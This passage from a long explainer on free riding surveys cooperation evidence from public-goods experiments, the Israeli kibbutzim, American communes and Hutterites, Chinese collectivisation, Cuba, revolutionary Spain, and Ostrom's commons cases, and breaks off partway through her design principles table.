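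Even this range is probably too wide, because the highest and lowest of 20 imprecise estimates are usually partly due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimated that real differences between the games accounted for only 37 per cent of the variation in the second wave. But a statistical model fitted to the first wave predicted about half of the variation in how well groups with punishment did in the second. None of the 553 people who tried the same forecasting task, including 53 academics, beat the model, and the academics did no better than the laypeople.

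Whether players could chat was the most important feature for the model's predictions. The researchers measured importance by scrambling each feature's values and checking how much worse the predictions became. Scrambling the chat information increased the error by 60 per cent, more than three times the increase for any other feature. Punishment consistently worked better when players could talk, and longer games made it more effective only if they could. Players may have used the chat to agree on how much to give and whom to punish, but the experiment did not test this.

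Punishment worked better when players could also reward one another. The damage a penalty did per coin spent on it made almost no difference to the predictions, so harsher fines in a real scheme may do little for a group that cannot discuss how to use them. Hobbes thought that agreements were useless without a threat of force, and in these games the threat was also much more useful when players could make agreements.

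Even without punishment, players in these games also gave far more than those in Weimann and colleagues' groups. Many of the games allowed chat or rewards, and many offered a higher return, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat the steep decline among silent, anonymous players as the normal result of voluntary cooperation.

### Small stakes, strangers and short games

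Students in Weimann and colleagues' experiment earned about 15 euros for 90 minutes. In the groups of 100 with the 4-cent return, someone who gave everything in all ten rounds earned 11.52 euros less than they would have by keeping everything. A person might accept that loss and still refuse to work an extra hour every day for others' benefit. Higher stakes can also favour cooperation, since a village about to lose its only fishery has more reason to act than students about to lose a few euros.

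The players are mostly strangers who never learn one another's names. They cannot shame a free rider in front of the neighbours or refuse to trade with a cheat, as the Turkana and the Maghribis could, so the experiments may understate how well a community can enforce cooperation. But anonymity also protects players who punish, whereas a villager who fines a neighbour may have to live beside them for decades, and the quarrel may spread to both families.

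The length of a game can change its result. If Gürerk and colleagues had stopped after four rounds, they would have found that players who chose sanctions earned less than those who did not. Thirty rounds is long for this research, but in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment it took little more than an hour. No group in these studies had to maintain its rules for years or teach them to children who had not agreed to them.

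The experimenters also do much of the monitoring and enforcement that a government or a well-run association would otherwise have to do. Their software records every contribution correctly and collects every fine, so no player can hide income or refuse to pay. Players who choose sanctions therefore get a system that already works, whereas farmers who want to fine a neighbour for overgrazing have to count his cows and find a way to make him pay.

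## How long did communities that shared everything equally last?

Most nineteenth-century American communes broke up within twenty years. The Israeli kibbutzim shared their income equally for most of the twentieth century, and the Hutterites of North America still hold their property in common. Members of all these communities could leave, so the communities offer the closest historical test of a system that relies on unselfishness. Members also had to do work that software does in laboratory experiments, such as finding out who had done their share.

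### Three ways for equal sharing to fail

A community that practises equal sharing divides its income equally, or by need, regardless of what each member produces. Abramitzky (2011), in *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality-Incentives Trade-Off*, gives three reasons an economist would expect this not to last. Members may shirk, because in a kibbutz of 440 people, the average size when Abramitzky wrote, someone whose extra hour produces 25 euros gets back less than 6 cents. The most productive members may leave for places that pay them more. And people who would earn little elsewhere may be especially keen to join.

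When the most productive members leave a community that shares income equally, the average falls, which can lead others to leave. Suppose 100 members could earn between 20,000 and 40,000 euros a year elsewhere, spread evenly, and each produces as much inside the community as they could earn outside. Everyone receives the average, 30,000. If leavers lose nothing else, everyone who could earn more than 30,000 goes. The average then drops to 25,000, so everyone who could earn more than that goes too, and this continues until hardly anyone is left. If leavers give up a home and companionship that they value at 4,000 euros a year, departures stop when 40 members remain. If they give up 10,000, nobody leaves, because even the most productive member would earn only 10,000 more elsewhere.

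### How the kibbutzim kept it going

Ten men and two women founded the first kibbutz, Degania, near the Sea of Galilee in 1910, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's kibbutzim adapt to war, privatization, and a changing future*. Most other kibbutzim date from the 1930s and 1940s. Members handed over whatever they earned, owned no private property and ate in a communal dining hall, and for decades their children lived together in separate houses. The kibbutz population grew from about 69,000 in 1952 to a peak of about 125,000 around 1990. Nearly every kibbutz shared its income equally until the mid-1990s.

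The founders of the kibbutzim hoped to create a "new human being" who cared more about the group than about himself. But Abramitzky points out that equal sharing also appealed to self-interest, because it worked as insurance. The founders were young, had similar prospects and had come to a country where they could buy little insurance. Malaria could keep half of a kibbutz's workers in bed on a given day. People who don't yet know whether they will be strong or sickly may gladly promise to share, but the promise becomes harder to keep once some of them learn that they are strong.

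The kibbutzim made that promise hard to break. Members had no house to sell and no savings, and anyone who left received only a modest sum. For many years the kibbutzim also discouraged higher education. By the 1970s they let members study subjects the community needed, such as agronomy, but not law, which would have been more useful to someone planning to leave.

Kibbutzim were careful about newcomers too. Early recruits mostly arrived in groups from youth movements or the army, when they were too young for anyone to know who would be productive. Since the mid-1980s a central organisation has screened applicants, who then live in the kibbutz for a year or two before the members vote on them.

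Shirkers on a kibbutz had little chance of going unnoticed, because colleagues were also neighbours and anyone could count the bags of oranges a fellow picker had filled. The kibbutzim rarely expelled or fined anyone. A veteran of Degania recalled that nobody said a word to a man who shirked, but the atmosphere around him in the dining hall was such that "the following morning he got up and left".

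It is debatable whether all of this cooperation was voluntary. Members could leave and keep everything they earned afterwards, but they lost their share of property they had spent years building up. People born in a kibbutz had also never agreed to those terms.

The kibbutzim also had support from the Zionist movement, and later the state of Israel, because they settled and defended land. The historian Henry Near thought that without this support they might have been no more than "a handful of eccentric communities". Their decades of equal sharing are therefore partly evidence of what a community can do with support from a sympathetic government.

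### Which of the failures happened?

The departure of productive members is the best documented of the three. Abramitzky followed 1,577 people who lived in a kibbutz in 1983 and found that 343 of them, or 22 per cent, had left by 1995. More educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. People who move from the countryside to cities tend to be better educated anyway, but the pattern was stronger in the kibbutzim than in other rural areas. Overall, kibbutz members were less likely to leave than other rural Israelis, as one would expect if they had more to lose by leaving.

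Those who joined a kibbutz in the same period had been earning about 20 per cent less than those who did not, but only 90 people in the sample of 16,789 joined. Less educated people were no more likely to join than others, probably because the kibbutzim turned them away. Screeners can check a diploma more easily than they can judge how productive an applicant will be.

The evidence on shirking is mixed. In four censuses between 1961 and 1995, kibbutz members reported longer working hours than other Jewish Israelis, both urban and rural. This rules out free riding by working fewer hours, but members could still have done little in the hours they worked. In a 2005 survey, by which time many kibbutzim had given up equal sharing, members of the more equal ones rated their community's work ethic lower, even when compared with members of similarly wealthy kibbutzim, but rated its social atmosphere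 and cultural life higher.

### Debt and the move to unequal pay

The kibbutzim borrowed heavily in the early 1980s to build houses and factories. Inflation was high and lenders often did not adjust loans for it, so the real value of the debts seemed likely to fall. Then the government raised interest rates sharply to stop the inflation, and many kibbutzim could not repay.

Debt is particularly dangerous to equal sharing when members can escape it by leaving. In the example above, suppose that leaving costs each member 10,000 euros a year, just enough to keep everyone, and that the community then has to repay 200,000 euros a year. Each of the 100 members initially pays 2,000 euros a year, but this share rises whenever someone leaves. About 28 members leave before departures stop, and if the repayments are 300,000 euros a year, departures never stop.

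Creditors eventually wrote off some of the real debts and rescheduled others, but living standards in many kibbutzim fell substantially. In the mid-1990s, a high-tech boom raised what skilled members could earn in the cities. Government support had declined, and Israelis could now buy insurance that only a kibbutz had once provided. Each generation had also been less committed to the founders' ideals than the one before, partly because people born in a kibbutz had not chosen to live there.

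From the late 1990s, one kibbutz after another voted to let members keep much of what they earned. The change needed three-quarters of the votes at a general meeting, and some kibbutzim voted several times before it passed. The "renewed" kibbutzim, as Israelis call them, kept some sharing. Members pay a progressive tax into a mutual aid fund, which supports those with low incomes, according to Palgi in *Kibbutz*. By the beginning of 2010, 192 kibbutzim, about 70 per cent of the total, had made the change, according to The Forward's *The Kibbutz at 100*. Degania had done so in 2007.

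Estimates of how many kibbutzim kept equal sharing depend on how it is defined. Abramitzky reports that about 15 per cent still had full equal sharing in 2004, while the Jerusalem Institute cites a survey that classed 29 per cent as collective around 2013. The second figure probably includes kibbutzim that shared most income equally but paid extra for some work.

Wealthier kibbutzim were more likely to keep equal sharing. Kibbutzim in the more strongly socialist of the two main federations were also more likely to keep it, by almost 20 percentage points. Both patterns fit the theory, because wealth gives members something to lose by leaving and conviction makes them less inclined to leave. But conviction seems to have delayed the move away from equal sharing more than it prevented it. By the end of 2025, only 11 per cent of kibbutzim in one federation and 12 per cent in the other were collective.

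### What members thought of the change

*The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2022) studied the reform using about 14,600 survey responses from 240 kibbutzim between 1993 and 2011. Kibbutzim changed their pay in different years, so the researchers could compare those that had already changed with those that had not yet.

Before the reform, members rated their community's work ethic at 3.11 on a five-point scale, and the reform raised this by about half a point. Their rating of its economy rose by 0.21 from 2.94. They reported no improvement in relations between members. These ratings are opinions rather than measurements of output, and people who had voted for a painful change may have wanted to believe it had worked. Still, the large rise in the work ethic rating is the best evidence that members had been holding back under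 equal sharing, as one had suggested when he called his kibbutz a "paradise for parasites".

The reform also changed what members believed. Support for unequal wages rose, even among older and less educated members, whose incomes stood to fall relative to their neighbours'. Support for overall equality fell slightly, but support for helping weaker members rose. The slogan "from each according to his ability, to each according to his needs" had been only moderately popular before the reform, and its popularity did not fall. The paper's abstract reports lower support for joint ownership of the means of production, but its detailed results show no effect. Some of the change in attitudes began about two years before the reform took effect, while members were arguing about it, so the debate may have persuaded people.

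### The kibbutzim that still share

*Collective and Hybrid Kibbutzim*, a Hebrew-language survey (Getz and Goldemberg, 2026), reports that 33 kibbutzim remained collective at the end of 2025, one in eight of the total and six fewer than five years earlier. They averaged 312 members each, or about 10,000 altogether. Four had already decided to change, and eight were discussing it.

Seven of the 33 are hybrids, in which existing members go on sharing equally but all new members join on the renewed terms. The equal-sharing group will therefore shrink as its members die or switch. Even in the collective kibbutzim, about 60 per cent charge members for electricity and for meals in the dining hall, and three-quarters allow private cars.

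People in collective kibbutzim are fairly content. In Palgi and Orchan's February 2026 survey of 1,963 people (*Survey of Public Opinion in the Kibbutzim 2026*, in Hebrew), they rated their community better in most respects than people in renewed kibbutzim did. More of them expected the community's help in illness, old age or hardship, but more also reported tension and quarrels between members. Since most of the struggling kibbutzim gave up equal sharing long ago, these ratings may have more to do with which communities kept it than with its effects.

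The total kibbutz population has almost doubled since 2005, and most kibbutzim have long waiting lists, according to *The Share of Kibbutzim with Equity of More Than 100 Million Shekels Has Almost Doubled* (Padova, 2026), a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes. But few of the newcomers can be joining an equal-sharing community, and many live in a renewed kibbutz without becoming members.

### Religious and secular communes in America

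Nineteenth-century Americans founded dozens of communes. One of the most famous, Robert Owen's New Harmony in Indiana, admitted almost anyone. Hundreds of people came in 1825, adopted a constitution based on equality in 1826, and had abandoned the experiment by 1827.

The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared the survival of 200 American communes, 112 secular and 88 religious, in *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000). Twenty years after they were founded, 39 per cent of the religious communes still existed, but only 6 per cent of the secular ones did.

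Sosis and Eric Bressler looked for the reason in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003). To test whether burdensome demands keep out free riders, they collected data on 83 communes, 30 of them religious, and counted the demands each made on its members, such as giving up alcohol, wearing particular clothes, fasting or cutting ties with outsiders. Suppose membership is worth 8,000 euros a year to a believer and 5,000 to somebody who only wants free meals. Rules as unpleasant as losing 6,000 euros a year will deter the second person but not the first.

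Religious communes made more than twice as many demands of their members as secular ones, and the religious communes that demanded more lasted longer. Among secular communes, strictness made no clear difference to how long they lasted, which the simple version of the theory does not explain. Sosis and Bressler suggested that people may accept a sacrifice more readily when they regard it as sacred, whereas members of a secular commune can always ask what a dress code is for.

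These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. A commune that lasts fifty years has more time to make rules and leaves more records in which historians can count them. The secular communes are also an imperfect test of equal sharing, because not all of them practised it. Those inspired by the French writer Charles Fourier, for example, sold shares and paid members partly according to their work and skill. Their collapse shows how hard it is to run any new community, even one that doesn't pay its members equally.

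### The Hutterites

The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect, adopted common ownership in Moravia in 1528. They gave it up more than once in the following centuries, usually under persecution or after internal quarrels, and later revived it. About 1,300 of them emigrated to the United States in the 1870s. Most chose private farms, but the few hundred who wanted to share everything founded three colonies. Their descendants now number around 50,000, in roughly 500 colonies across the northern plains of the United States and Canada.

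A colony divides when it approaches about 150 people. A larger colony would have more adults than managerial jobs, and its members would find it harder to monitor everyone's work. Before dividing, the colony saves for years to buy land and build a second settlement, then draws up two lists of families, balanced by age and skills. In many colonies, members draw lots shortly before the move to decide which group will go.

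The Hutterites use the same methods as the early kibbutzim, but more strictly. Children grow up speaking a German dialect and usually leave school early. Adults who leave take almost nothing, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that members expelled from a colony for changing their religion had no claim to its property. The sect has grown almost entirely through its high birth rate, so it rarely has to decide whether to admit outsiders. The Hutterites show that equal sharing can outlast its founders by generations among people taught from childhood to regard private property as a sin.

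### Plymouth's "common course"

American opponents of socialism often cite a much shorter experiment. The English settlers who landed at Plymouth in 1620 farmed together and drew their food from a common store. William Bradford, their governor, wrote in *Of Plymouth Plantation* that this caused confusion and discontent. Young men resented working for other men's wives and children without pay. The strong received no more than the weak, and wives considered it "a kind of slavery" to cook and wash for men who were not their husbands.

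In 1623 the settlers were short of food and gave each family its own plot for growing corn. Bradford reported that this "made all hands very industrious", and that women who had pleaded weakness now went willingly to the fields with their small children. He concluded that Plato had been wrong to think abolishing private property would make a community flourish.

Common ownership was, however, a condition of the settlers' loan from London investors, not an ideal they had chosen. The terms put all profits, houses and land into a joint stock for seven years, after which investors and settlers would divide everything according to their shares. The settlers had wanted to keep their houses and gardens and have two days a week to work for themselves, and they objected when the investors refused. They were more like employees due a share of a company's profits years later than members of a commune.

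The settlers were also desperate for other reasons. About half of them died in the first winter, and later ships brought more people without enough food. The rain that ended the summer drought of 1623 may have helped produce a good harvest that year. But Bradford says that the settlers planted much more corn, and they did so before anyone knew what the weather would be. His account is therefore reasonable evidence that people work harder for their own families than for a common store. It is much weaker evidence about people who want to share, and three years under somebody else's contract is a poor measure of how long such people could keep sharing.

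### What counts as success?

Few organisations of any kind last long. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The Mortality of Companies*, found that half of publicly traded North American companies disappear within about a decade, whatever their age. At that rate, a quarter would survive for twenty years, a lower share than for religious communes but a higher one than for secular communes. The comparison is rough, since many companies disappear because another firm buys them, and a company has to be fairly successful before it can sell shares to the public. Still, a commune's collapse after fifteen years no more proves that sharing is impossible than a company's collapse proves that business is impossible.

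A community can also last a long time without succeeding, because its members cannot afford to leave. The kibbutzim that changed their pay did not collapse. After equal sharing had served two or three generations, their members voted to replace it with something they preferred.

Only about one Jewish Israeli in twenty lived in a kibbutz even in the early 1950s, and most of the Hutterites who crossed the Atlantic preferred private farms. Because the members of these communities were volunteers, we cannot infer from them that a whole population could live this way. Even these volunteers relied on screening, gossip and costly exits, so a system that had to take everyone would presumably need more of these safeguards, or some substitute for them.

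None of these communities was large. The biggest collective kibbutz today has 1,100 members, and early proposals to merge all the kibbutzim into one failed. Abramitzky argues that peer pressure works best where people know one another well, although he found that smaller kibbutzim were no more likely than larger ones to keep equal sharing. Size may therefore matter little up to about a thousand people, but nobody has tried voluntary equal sharing with a hundred thousand. The kibbutzim and the Hutterites both grew by founding more communities, which helped one another but kept separate accounts. Even when the kibbutz movement had 120,000 people, each member shared an income with only a few hundred others.

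## What happened when governments and revolutions replaced pay with duty?

Production often suffered, but free riding was not always the main reason. In China between 1959 and 1961, the government did most of the damage by moving workers out of farming and taking too much grain from those who stayed. Free riding probably did hold back Chinese collective farms over the next two decades, and it contributed to the absenteeism that led Cuba to give up moral incentives. Most of the people involved could not refuse to take part, so these cases are weak evidence of how far unselfishness can go and better evidence of what happens when a state removes both the reward for work and the freedom to leave.

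### China's collectives and the right to leave

In 1953 China's government began combining family farms into collectives. Peasants first joined small groups of neighbours, then cooperatives of more than 100 households and, in the autumn of 1958, "people's communes" of about 5,000 households. Lin and Yang's *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine* (1998) gives official figures for grain output of 200 million tonnes in 1958, 170 million in 1959 and 144 million in 1960. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

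Justin Lin's *Collectivization and China's Agricultural Crisis in 1959-1961* (1990) argued that China's farm collectives had worked while households were free to withdraw, and failed because the government took that freedom away in 1958. Farm work is hard to supervise, so a collective depends on an unwritten agreement among its members to work hard. If some members shirk, the hard-working households can leave, and the shirkers lose what they were gaining from the collective. The threat of that loss discourages shirking, but it disappears once nobody can leave. Lin described this as a change from a repeated game to a one-time game.

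That description is debatable, because members who cannot leave still work together every year and can respond to shirking by shirking themselves. Suppose a household earns 100 by farming alone, 130 in a collective where everyone works hard, 60 in one where everyone shirks, and 150 if it shirks while the others work. If the others would respond to shirking by leaving, Taylor's formula for repeated games gives a minimum discount factor of 0.4. If they cannot leave but would all shirk permanently, the minimum falls to 0.22 because the penalty is harsher. Lin and Yang cite a related argument by the economist MacLeod, who thought that cooperatives need to make leaving costly, as the kibbutzim did, so that members don't shirk and then quit.

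The right to leave also limits the damage when cooperation fails. A household that could earn 100 alone won't stay long in a collective that brings it 60, but without the right to leave, it may be stuck there for twenty years.

Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, tested how voluntary participation affected cooperation between paired students at the University of Nottingham. Each student had 20 tokens and played once. A token kept was worth 3 points to its owner, and a token contributed was worth 2 points to each of the pair. Students who had to play contributed 22 per cent of their tokens, as did those who could decline beforehand but chose to play. In a third version, each player saw what the other had contributed and could then cancel the game, which left both with 61 points. These players contributed 47 per cent.

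The threat was strong because either player could undo the whole arrangement. A player who kept everything while their partner gave everything would earn 100 points if the partner accepted, but only 61 if the partner cancelled. In contrast, a household that left a cooperative of 100 households could not take back the season's work, and the other 99 would remain. The experiment supports Lin's general idea that the option to leave can deter free riding, but the effect may be much weaker in a group the size of a Chinese collective.

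### Could peasants really leave before 1958?

Historical evidence poses a more serious problem for Lin's argument. Kung (1993) objected in *Transaction costs and peasants' choice of institutions* that the authorities had not respected the supposed right to leave, and that collectives did supervise their members' work.

For *China's Great Leap* (2001), An, Li and Yang asked experts in each province when official policy had made membership compulsory. In 1955, 20 per cent of the provinces in their sample did not allow people to leave. By 1957 the figure was 60 per cent, yet national grain output did not fall until 1959. Official policy may not reflect what peasants could actually do, but if local officials also stopped people from leaving where the rules allowed it, the timing fits Lin's argument even less well.

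Another puzzle is that farm productivity rose while China was collectivising between 1954 and 1958, and rose again when it returned to household farming after 1978. Kung and Putterman (1997), in *China's collectivisation puzzle*, suggested that households may have kept organising much of the farm work themselves until 1958, even though the collectives owned the land. If so, the good harvests of the mid-1950s don't show that people will work hard for a common store when they are free to leave, because many farmers were not yet working in common.

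Lin and Yang defended the exit-right argument by pointing out that productivity fell suddenly in 1959 and stayed low until 1978. Bad weather could not explain such a long slump, and neither could the size of the communes, since the government soon returned the management of farming to smaller units. In An and colleagues' sample, the average unit that kept its own accounts grew from 22 households in 1954 to 2,675 in 1958, then shrank to 41 in 1962. This is a good argument against blaming size alone. But if Kung and Putterman are right, farm work itself also became collective in 1958, which could account for the long slump whether or not people had been free to leave before.

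### Diverted labour, seized grain and famine

Much of the fall in output had little to do with how willing people were to work. In 1958 China's government launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to overtake Britain's industrial output within fifteen years. Lin and Yang report that about 41 million workers, 21 per cent of the agricultural workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958. Roughly 17 million of them went into iron, steel and other heavy industry in the countryside. Local officials had also wildly exaggerated their harvests, so the government thought it had solved the grain problem and cut the area sown with grain by nearly 10 per cent in 1959.

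Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward* (2005), attributed 61 per cent of the decline in output to the diversion of resources and the excessive procurement of grain. Excessive procurement reduces output because underfed people cannot work as hard the next season. In a 2001 working paper, An and colleagues estimated that leaving peasants with 10 per cent less grain cut the next harvest by about 4 per cent. They attributed more than 80 per cent of the decline to the same two policies, so the precise share is uncertain.

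An and colleagues also tested Lin's explanation directly. In a simple version of their model, output was 6.3 per cent lower where people could not leave. When they allowed for hunger and for the labour diverted to steelmaking, the estimated effect shrank and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They noted that their data covered only the collective period and so could not rule out a lasting loss of productivity from compulsion. Dennis Tao Yang, who had defended Lin's hypothesis with him in 1998, co-wrote both the 2001 and 2005 studies. In a 2008 survey, *China's Agricultural Crisis and Famine of 1959–1961*, Yang again attributed the collapse in output mainly to planning failures and malnutrition.

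The famine needs a further explanation, and Lin did not claim that his hypothesis explained it. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculated that after procurement, rural areas as a whole still had almost three times as much food as they needed to avoid high mortality. They also found that death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person.

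They traced this pattern to how the government set its demands. It fixed each region's deliveries in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose officials expect a rich district to grow 400 kilograms of grain per person and a poor one 250, and plan to leave everyone with 200. They demand 200 kilograms per person from the rich district and 50 from the poor one. If both harvests are a quarter smaller than expected, the rich district keeps only 100 kilograms per person, while the poor one keeps about 138.

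Meng and colleagues estimated that this system accounted for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's total deaths, which they put at between 16.5 and 45 million. Under it, people in a district could starve even if they worked hard and shared everything fairly.

### Shirking in the production teams

From 1962 the basic unit of Chinese farming was a production team of about 20 to 30 neighbouring households. Members earned work points and divided the team's net income in proportion to their points. Lin (1996) explains in *Agricultural Development and Reform in China* that this can give people strong incentives if the points reflect what each person does.

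Suppose a team has 50 equally hard-working members. Land is scarce, so an extra hour's work adds only 1 yuan to the harvest, although the average hour brings in 2. If the team leader records the extra hour, the member who works it gains about 1.98 yuan, mostly at the other members' expense. If nobody notices it, the member gains 0.02 yuan. Extra work was hard to notice because people worked across many fields over several months, moved from job to job, and often did work whose quality nobody could judge until the harvest.

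Huaiyin Li's *Institutions and Work Incentives in Collective Farming in Maoist China* (2018) draws on interviews with 131 former members of farming teams from 16 provinces. Many remembered widespread shirking when teams paid by time. People weeding a field might sweep their hoes over the grass without cutting it, which villagers called "flying over the grass". When teams paid by the task, people competed to do more, though sometimes carelessly. One elderly villager estimated that four people paid by the task could do the work of five paid by time.

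The interviewees were recalling events from decades earlier, and the interviewers, mainly students and teachers, chose people they knew. But the interviews suggest that free riding depended heavily on how a team paid its members. According to Huaiyin Li, strongly egalitarian pay prevailed only in 1958–60 and 1966–69. For most of the period, therefore, the teams are better evidence about badly measured pay than about duty without pay.

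### The return to household farming

The share of China's production teams that had handed farming back to households rose from 1 per cent at the end of 1979 to 98 per cent at the end of 1983. Households contracted land from the collective, delivered a quota to the state and could keep or sell the rest. *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (Lin, 1992) attributed about half of the 42 per cent growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984 to this change.

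The effect of this change is hard to isolate because other things changed at the same time. Sun and Chen, in *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth*, note that the state raised its average purchase prices by 22 per cent in 1979, and that farmers were using much more fertiliser. They also describe Xu's 2012 objection that Lin had compared each year's output with the share of teams that had switched by the end of that year, even though some crops were harvested before the switch. When Xu used the previous year's share instead, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

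Sun and Chen also used the previous year's share, but they used bad weather to predict which provinces would switch. In their preferred estimate, a complete switch raised crop output by about 31 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent in Lin's. This doesn't fully answer Xu, because the estimate may include gains that household farming did not cause. Nearly all provinces switched within a few years of one another, and Sun and Chen's method could not separate the effect of the switch from the effects of other national changes in each year. They therefore dropped the controls for those yearly changes, which Xu had kept.

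If Lin's figure of 20 per cent is right, teams produced about five-sixths as much as households did from the same land, labour and fertiliser. That was a serious loss for a poor country, but output would have fallen much further if everyone had left the work to others.

It is also unclear how far peasants chose the change. Lin describes teams that secretly began dividing up their land in 1978, before the authorities approved. But according to Made in China Journal, villagers have repeatedly told interviewers that they were told to give up collective farming. In *Burying the Commune*, Eisenman (2014) argues that improvements in pay and agricultural research had been raising the communes' output substantially, and rejects the view that they were an economic failure.

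### Cuba's moral incentives

Cuba tried more deliberately to replace pay with duty. In *Socialism and Man in Cuba* (1965), Ernesto "Che" Guevara argued that a socialist economy had to create a new kind of person and could not do this with material rewards. From 1966 Fidel Castro's government cut bonuses and overtime pay, honoured good workers with medals and banners, and called on people to do unpaid work at weekends and during the sugar harvest. In 1968 it took over more than 50,000 small private businesses, removing most of the legal alternatives to working for the state.

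The largest campaign aimed to produce ten million tonnes of sugar in 1970. The harvest came to about 8.5 million tonnes, a Cuban record but well short of the target. The government had moved workers and transport out of other industries for the harvest, and in July 1970 Castro publicly listed the resulting falls in production. As in China, planners caused part of the damage by risking the economy to meet a single target.

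Absenteeism was a separate problem. By official accounts, about a fifth of the workforce was absent on a typical day in the late summer of 1970. The reliance on moral incentives was only one cause of this apparent free riding. Cubans still received wages, but rationing and shortages left them little to buy. Someone who could pay for the family's rations with part of a month's wages had little material reason to work the rest of the month. For many workers, the appeal to duty did not make up for the lost value of their wages.

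In 1971 the Cuban government passed a law against loafing, which required able-bodied men between 17 and 60 to work and threatened those who refused with up to two years of forced labour. The government also linked wages to output again and let workplaces reserve scarce goods, such as refrigerators and television sets, for good workers. The economy recovered in the following years, but world sugar prices also rose steeply, so we can't tell from the recovery how much the threats or the rewards achieved.

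Cuba's experience is evidence against relying on duty to staff an entire economy year after year. It is weaker evidence about volunteers, because social pressure and the lack of other employers made much of the "voluntary" work hard to refuse.

### The Spanish collectives

Revolutionary Spain is a closer test of voluntary sharing, though historians disagree about how close. After army officers rebelled against the Republic in July 1936, members of the anarchist and socialist unions took over factories and farmland in much of the territory where the rebellion failed. In eastern Aragon, people in several hundred villages formed collectives. Many paid a "family wage" based on household size rather than on the work members did, and some abolished money within the village.

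The collectives' output did not collapse. Figures from the Republic's agriculture ministry, cited by the historian Hugh Thomas, suggest that the wheat harvest rose by about a fifth in Aragon between 1936 and 1937 and fell by about a fifth in Catalonia, where collective farms were less common. The comparison is encouraging for the collectives, but it covers only two wartime harvests, and weather or poor records could explain much of the difference.

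Industry in Barcelona did worse. Michael Seidman's *Workers Against Work* (1991) describes widespread absence, lateness and resistance to working harder in the city's collectivised factories. Union managers responded with penalties and with piecework, which their own movement had long opposed. The factories had also lost markets and raw materials because of the war, so their falling output is a poor measure of how much workers shirked.

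The sharpest disagreement is about whether the peasants joined freely. Gaston Leval, an anarchist who visited many of the collectives, described them as largely voluntary. The historian Burnett Bolloten collected evidence that anarchists had pressed many smallholders into joining. Both could be right about different villages. Families could often stay out and keep as much land as they could work without hired labour. But militia columns from Barcelona had occupied much of Aragon, and people there had seen landowners and suspected supporters of the rebellion shot. A family might reasonably have been afraid to refuse. Where the collective also controlled the village's shops and ration coupons, staying out was hard even without a threat.

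In August 1937 the Republican government sent troops under the communist commander Enrique Líster to break up the anarchist-led council that ran Aragon, along with many of the region's collectives. Some peasants took their land back at once, which suggests that they had not wanted to share it. Others rebuilt their collectives after the troops left, when joining was no longer the safe choice. They are the best evidence from Spain that some peasants shared out of conviction. Franco's army overran Aragon in the spring of 1938, so no one could learn how long they would have continued.

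## Do people who share land, water and fisheries ruin them?

Often they do not. Villagers in Switzerland, Spain and Japan have kept shared pastures, canals and forests productive for centuries under rules they made and enforced themselves. But where users could not keep newcomers out, they have ruined fisheries, and hunters almost wiped out the North American bison. Most of the successful groups have been small and have usually protected what they shared by excluding outsiders.

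### Törbel's alpine pastures

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) collected successes and failures in managing shared resources. One of her best examples is Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Its families own their grainfields, gardens and hay meadows privately but share the high pastures where their cows spend the summer. In 1483 the villagers set up an association to regulate the pastures and forests. Under a rule of 1517, which Netting found still in force, no citizen may send more cows up to the pasture than he can feed through the winter.

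Under this rule, a herdsman cannot keep adding animals the way Hardin's herdsman does. A family can graze another cow in summer only if it has enough hay of its own to feed that cow until the following spring. Someone with hay for four cows cannot buy ten more in May, fatten them on the common grass and sell them in the autumn.

Cheating is also easy to detect. Hired herdsmen look after all the cows together, and somebody has to count the animals at the start of the summer because each family's share of the cheese depends on how many it sent. A local official fines anyone who exceeds the limit, and he keeps half the fine, so he has a personal reason to enforce the rule.

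The rule doesn't guarantee that the mountain can feed all the cows. If fertiliser doubled the villagers' hay, the limit on cows would double too, even if the mountain grew no more summer grass. But the citizens vote on the village statutes, so they could tighten the limit. Ostrom reports that the controls prevented overgrazing and that the land stayed productive for centuries. Late marriage and emigration helped by keeping the population down.

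Restricting who could use the commons also helped. An outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no right to use the common pasture. In other Swiss villages, residents without full rights had little or no use of the commons.

The villagers had known both private and common ownership for at least five centuries and used each where it worked best, so Netting rejected the idea that the common pasture was a relic from a time before private property. They shared land whose yield per hectare was low and unreliable. A family with only its own small plot on the mountain could lose all its grass in a bad summer, and sharing the entire pasture spread that risk among neighbours.

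### Water in Valencia

In 1435, 84 farmers who used two canals near Valencia met in a monastery to approve rules for sharing the water. When water is low, farms take it in a fixed order along the canal. A farmer may use as much as his crops need but must not waste any, and if he isn't ready when the water arrives, he misses his turn. The next farmer therefore waits nearby and will notice at once if the one before him takes too long, so neither has to make a special effort to monitor the other.

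Disputes go to a water court that meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. Its members are the elected heads of the canals, who must farm irrigated land themselves. They question both sides without lawyers and decide immediately. The head of the canal involved takes no part.

Old books of fines from nearby Castellón give some idea of how well such rules worked. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, and that guards recorded about 200 thefts, less than 1 per cent of the chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers passed up about 97 per cent of their chances. This slightly overstates their restraint, since a farmer whose crops were wet enough had no reason to steal. Most fines were a few pennies.

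### Eight design principles

In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom recalled spending weeks looking for specific rules that all the lasting systems shared and finding none. The rules differed because cows, water and firewood pose different problems. She then looked for more general features and arrived at eight, which she called design principles.

| Principle | How it counters free riding |
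|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Outsiders cannot take what members have saved by holding back. |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions | Nobody can take a large share and leave the work to others, so fewer members come to resent the rules and ignore them. |
| 3. A say for most users in changing the rules | Users can replace rules that no longer fit or that nobody can enforce. |
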